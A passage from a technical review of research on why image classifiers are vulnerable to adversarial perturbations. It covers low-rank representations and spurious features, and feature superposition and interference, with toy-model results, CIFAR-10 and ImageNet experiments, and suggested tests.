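As Park and colleagues gave this term more weight, accuracy fell sharply on the exceptions but stayed fairly high on the images that followed the rule. Encouraging low rank seems to make the network lose information about digit shape before colour. This fits Murali and colleagues' finding that networks rely on spurious features that are easier to learn than the core ones.

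They also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the network's activations. When 95% of the training images followed the colour rule, the decoder could reconstruct both the digit and its colour. After training with the rank term, the reconstructed digits became blurred and often changed to the digit that usually went with the background colour.

The first of these results agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that the core features often survive in the penultimate layer of a biased network. The second suggests that lowering the rank can remove core features, in which case few would be left for a retrained last layer to use.

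### Using a biased network to find the exceptions

Park and colleagues turned this effect into a debiasing method. They deliberately train one network to rely on the spurious feature, then use its mistakes to find the training images that break the rule:

1. Train a network with the rank term, so that it relies heavily on the spurious feature.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies, which are probably exceptions.
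3. Train the main network with extra weight on those images.

An ordinary network is less useful for the second step because it can memorise the exceptions and classify them correctly. On the coloured digits, an ordinary network misclassified only 19.8% of the exceptions. A network trained with the rank term misclassified 95.9% of them, and 98.8% of its mistakes were exceptions. On Waterbirds, the share of exceptions misclassified rose from 11.7% to 55.0% with the rank term.

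The rank term doesn't use labels, so Park and colleagues can apply it while a network learns from unlabelled images. They need labels only afterwards, when they train a simple classifier on top of the network and check which images it gets wrong.

The method doesn't remove all reliance on the spurious feature. In a harder test, the left and right halves of the background had different colours, each of which usually indicated the digit. The method raised average accuracy over four groups of images from 58.4% to 73.6%. But when neither colour matched the digit, accuracy rose only from 7.6% to 18.3%.

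Low rank can therefore accompany greater robustness to attack or greater reliance on a spurious feature, and a single network could have both. A network that classified coloured digits only by their average background colour would need to represent just a few numbers. Like the earlier brightness classifier, it would resist small changes to the pixels, but it would misclassify every digit on a background of the wrong colour.

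So whether low dimension is desirable depends on which features remain. One could test whether the two effects occur together in practice by attacking networks trained with Park and colleagues' rank term and by evaluating Sanyal and colleagues' low-rank networks on images that break a colour rule.

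## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, so it has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the network uses it to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some classes must therefore share dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that corresponds to one direction in the layer's activations. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap.

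If attackers can exploit the overlap, robustness should depend on how many features share each dimension, not on the number of dimensions alone.

### Overlap and interference

Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose a layer has one unit, with activation h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features that are usually zero and never negative. The next layer can recover x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), with errors only when both features are present, which happens in 0.25% of inputs if each occurs independently in 5%. The ReLU is essential because the best linear read-out would explain only half of each feature's variance, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

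An attacker doesn't have to respect these odds. Suppose a layer stores three features in two units, along unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Its activation is x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and the network reads feature 1 by projecting the activation onto v₁. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the read-out is

x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. If the attacker lowers x₂ and x₃ by ε/√2 each, a change of total length ε, the read-out of feature 1 rises by about 0.71ε even though x₁ has not changed. With three units, the three directions could be perpendicular, and then the read-out would not rise at all.

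The same calculation works for larger layers. When n unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker can shift one feature's read-out by up to ε · √(n/m − 1) without changing that feature's own input. For a given ε, this limit depends only on n/m, the number of features per dimension. It is 2ε both for 100 features in 20 dimensions and for 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

The participation ratio can't give this number because it counts the directions that the activations use, not the features that share them. This distinction may also help explain why low-rank training had mixed effects. Restricting a layer to fewer dimensions makes its features overlap more if the network keeps them all, but not if it drops enough of them.

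### Toy models with sparse features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. The networks stored more features when the features were sparser. They measured vulnerability by calculating the most harmful input changes directly from the weights, limiting the length of each change to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

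Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute with overlapping features, not just store them. Computing the absolute value of one feature normally takes two ReLU units, so 40 units can normally handle 20 features. When they trained a 40-unit network on 100 features, each unit handled a single feature if the features were common and several if they were very rare.

Adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations to the training loss removed superposition from the toy networks, but it also made them reconstruct the features less accurately. If superposition makes real networks vulnerable, removing it could similarly worsen their performance.

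In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the vulnerability experiment. They trained 30 networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units, and varied the probability that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. They estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared weights, since each stored feature has a direction of length about 1. Dividing this estimate by the number of hidden units gives features per dimension.

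With the attack from the original study, features per dimension and vulnerability correlated at about 0.99. A more ordinary attack adds a little random noise and then takes one gradient step. With that attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but it dipped sharply at the point where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs, like x₁ and x₂ in the one-unit example. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension.

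Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so the networks weren't all tested under the same conditions. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should favour the networks with more superposition, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. Their adversarial training experiment partly avoids this problem by comparing networks with the same feature sparsity. Training on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs lowered both vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, average interference was twice as high in the one without adversarial training.

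They conclude that robustness controls superposition. But they changed the training method, which could affect robustness and superposition separately. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the training must have improved something else too, perhaps the arrangement of the features.

### Predicting an attack from the feature directions

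Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task whose correct answer they could calculate for any input. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m units with a weight matrix W, then computes k class scores from those units, where k is larger than m. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

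Both steps are linear, so the most effective change of a given length has a simple formula. To raise the score of class t relative to class s, the attacker moves the input along

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where wₜ and wₛ are the weight vectors of the two classes. Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and wₜ − wₛ. The attack can therefore alter numbers that belong to neither class.

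PGD found almost the same changes as the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This close match mainly confirms that PGD works well on this task. It is limited evidence for superposition, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, whether or not its features overlap.

The experiments that change the amount of overlap are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes in layers of two and five dimensions. Robust accuracy fell steeply as the classes became more crowded:

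| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes can't be the main reason for the fall, because the network kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. Features per dimension doesn't completely determine robustness either, since the two rows differ considerably in every column.

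The arrangement of the features also matters. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with two versions, each with three classes in two dimensions, or 1.5 features per dimension. In both versions, class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). Class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2 in the first version and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 leaves the input for class 3 alone in the first version but lowers it strongly in the second. A change of length ε can shift the gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 by up to 1.41ε in the first version, the same as if all three directions were perpendicular, and by up to 2ε in the second.

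This may help explain why attacks computed for one network often fool another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks even if their individual units differ. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starts on data with three patterns of correlation:

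- When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When classes tended to occur in fixed pairs, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

### From toy models to image classifiers

To look for the same effect in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, the layer had between 2 and 10 dimensions. In one example, an attack that made a vision transformer label a truck as a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. They compared how much each attack changed the scores of the other eight classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was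 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10.

A ResNet-50 gave a similar result (0.80 and 0.33) and was at least 94% accurate on clean images at both widths. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the narrow layer causing a large loss of accuracy, as it did in the transformer.

Part of the trend probably comes from the measure itself. In a plane, any movement that favours the target class over the original one must point within 90 degrees of wₜ − wₛ. If class directions were evenly spread and all such movements equally likely, the expected correlation would be roughly 0.6. With more dimensions, a successful attack can move in more unrelated directions, so the correlation would fall even if overlap had nothing to do with the attack's success.

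A more serious difficulty is that overlap hardly affected how often attacks on the transformer succeeded. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%. But accuracy under PGD attacks with a small budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, which was a fall from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy.

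Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity doesn't explain the networks' vulnerability, because accuracy on ordinary corrupted images did rise with clean accuracy (from 50.2% to 77.2%). That seems right, but the figures are also evidence against superposition in this layer being the main cause. Overlap between the class directions seems to have more influence on which other classes an attack disturbs than on whether the attack works. Harmful interference could still arise in earlier layers, which the narrow layer doesn't control.

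They found the same pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of directions needed to explain 95% of the activations' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, the correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how many succeed.

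Researchers could use image classifiers to test Stevinson and colleagues' account of why attacks transfer between networks. When the team fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the arrangement of the CIFAR-10 classes varied between random starts. If attacks transfer mainly because networks share an arrangement, they should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks.

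Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in a full ImageNet classifier, ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. With the number of directions per activation fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the classifier was adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust classifiers have less superposition, and say they can't think of another reason for the difference.

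One possible reason is that robust activations vary along fewer directions. A few directions would then be enough to reconstruct them, whether or not the features overlap. Measuring the participation ratio of the same layers would help check this.

The 2.8-fold increase in active features under PGD, mentioned earlier, comes from the same autoencoders. According to a September 2025 correction notice, a bug in Gorton and Lewis's plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images, but the 2.8 figure is from the corrected version. Attacks that combine interference from many features would produce such an increase. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation.

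### Counting effective features

The sum of squared weights works as a count of features in the toy models because the same weights store and reconstruct the features, which fixes their scale. In most networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave the output unchanged. This would quadruple the count even though the features had not changed.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how much the network uses them instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and record how strongly each feature responds across many inputs. Feature i's share of the total response is pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

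F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective number of features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of the response. Dividing F by the number of units gives effective features per unit. In a layer of two units, four features with equal shares give an F of 4, or 2 per unit. If one feature accounts for 70% of the response and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6, or 1.3 per unit. The effective rank uses the same formula, but it counts perpendicular directions, so it can't exceed the width of the layer.

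In toy networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the true weights. In other networks, the feature count depends on the size of the autoencoder and how strongly its training favours sparsity. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

They used the measure to test a simple prediction. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD at several budgets and found effects in both directions:

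| Network and task | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer of 8 units, MNIST | fewer on every task |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, MNIST | more, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | up to four times as many |

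Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one with scarce capacity keeps fewer features, as the simple hypothesis predicts. In ResNet-18, the late layers no longer gained features when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

Some of Bereska and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly. On three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features with two classes than with three. The researchers don't explain either pattern.

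Their findings needn't contradict those of Gorton and Lewis for ResNet-18. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the same architecture could have spare capacity on CIFAR-10 but too little on ImageNet. The two studies also use different signs of superposition, and neither tested for both in the same network.

An increase in effective features rules out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces their number, but it is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability. The changes in the table are relative to the same network without adversarial training, so a wide layer might go from 0.3 effective features per unit to 0.6 without any features needing to overlap. A crowded layer could also gain features while arranging them less harmfully, as in the three-class example. Testing this would require measuring the overlaps as well as counting the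 features.

### Should narrow networks be less robust?

In 2022, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared blurred images) found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, one might expect the reverse, because a narrower layer has fewer dimensions for its features.

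Defenders of the superposition account can reply that if both networks learn the same features and have the same total number of units, they needn't differ in features per unit, because the deep network could spread its features over more layers. But every layer still has to pass on whatever the later layers need to identify the class, so a narrow layer has to carry more information per unit. Which effect matters more depends on how many features each layer holds, which can't be determined from width alone.

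Depth also changes how a network amplifies small disturbances, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. It does rule out the simple claim that narrower networks are always less robust. The nearly flat robust accuracy in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, where depth stayed constant, is also evidence against that claim.

Larger networks don't necessarily have less superposition. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks use additional capacity to represent rarer features, so the number of features grows with the number of dimensions. This could explain why size alone improves robustness only weakly. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any effect of width is compatible with it unless researchers also measure the features.

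Shi and colleagues, who reviewed this evidence in September 2026, accept that the controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but say it is unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks. They also caution that the studies of image classifiers rely on indirect measures, such as autoencoder error or overlaps in the final layer.

### Changing superposition in a full-size network

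To show that superposition causes vulnerability, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition without training on attacked images. They could try the penalty on hidden activations that removed superposition from Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. They could also try dropout, which switches off random units during training and cut the number of effective features by up to half in Bereska and colleagues' small networks.

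Both methods could also make the network less sensitive to input pixels, which might improve robustness by itself. A fair comparison would therefore need networks with similar clean accuracy and gradients but different numbers of features per dimension. The researchers would also have to test them with strong attacks such as AutoAttack, to avoid mistaking masked gradients for robustness.

A more selective experiment would keep the numbers of features and dimensions fixed and change only how the features are arranged. In ResNet-18, researchers could fix the 1,000 class directions before training the other layers as usual. One version would spread the directions as evenly as 512 dimensions allow, and another would give unrelated classes strongly overlapping directions. If interference in the final layer reduces robustness, the second version should be less robust, especially for the classes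 whose directions overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues ran a test in toy networks that researchers could adapt to the hidden layers of a full-size network. They kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training, and attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. In a full-size network, researchers would first have to identify a hidden feature that attacks exploit, then train the network to keep that feature's direction separate from the others. As a control, they could do the same for a randomly chosen feature. If attacks no longer disturbed the protected feature but succeeded just as often, superposition would explain the form of the attacks better than it explains why the network is vulnerable.
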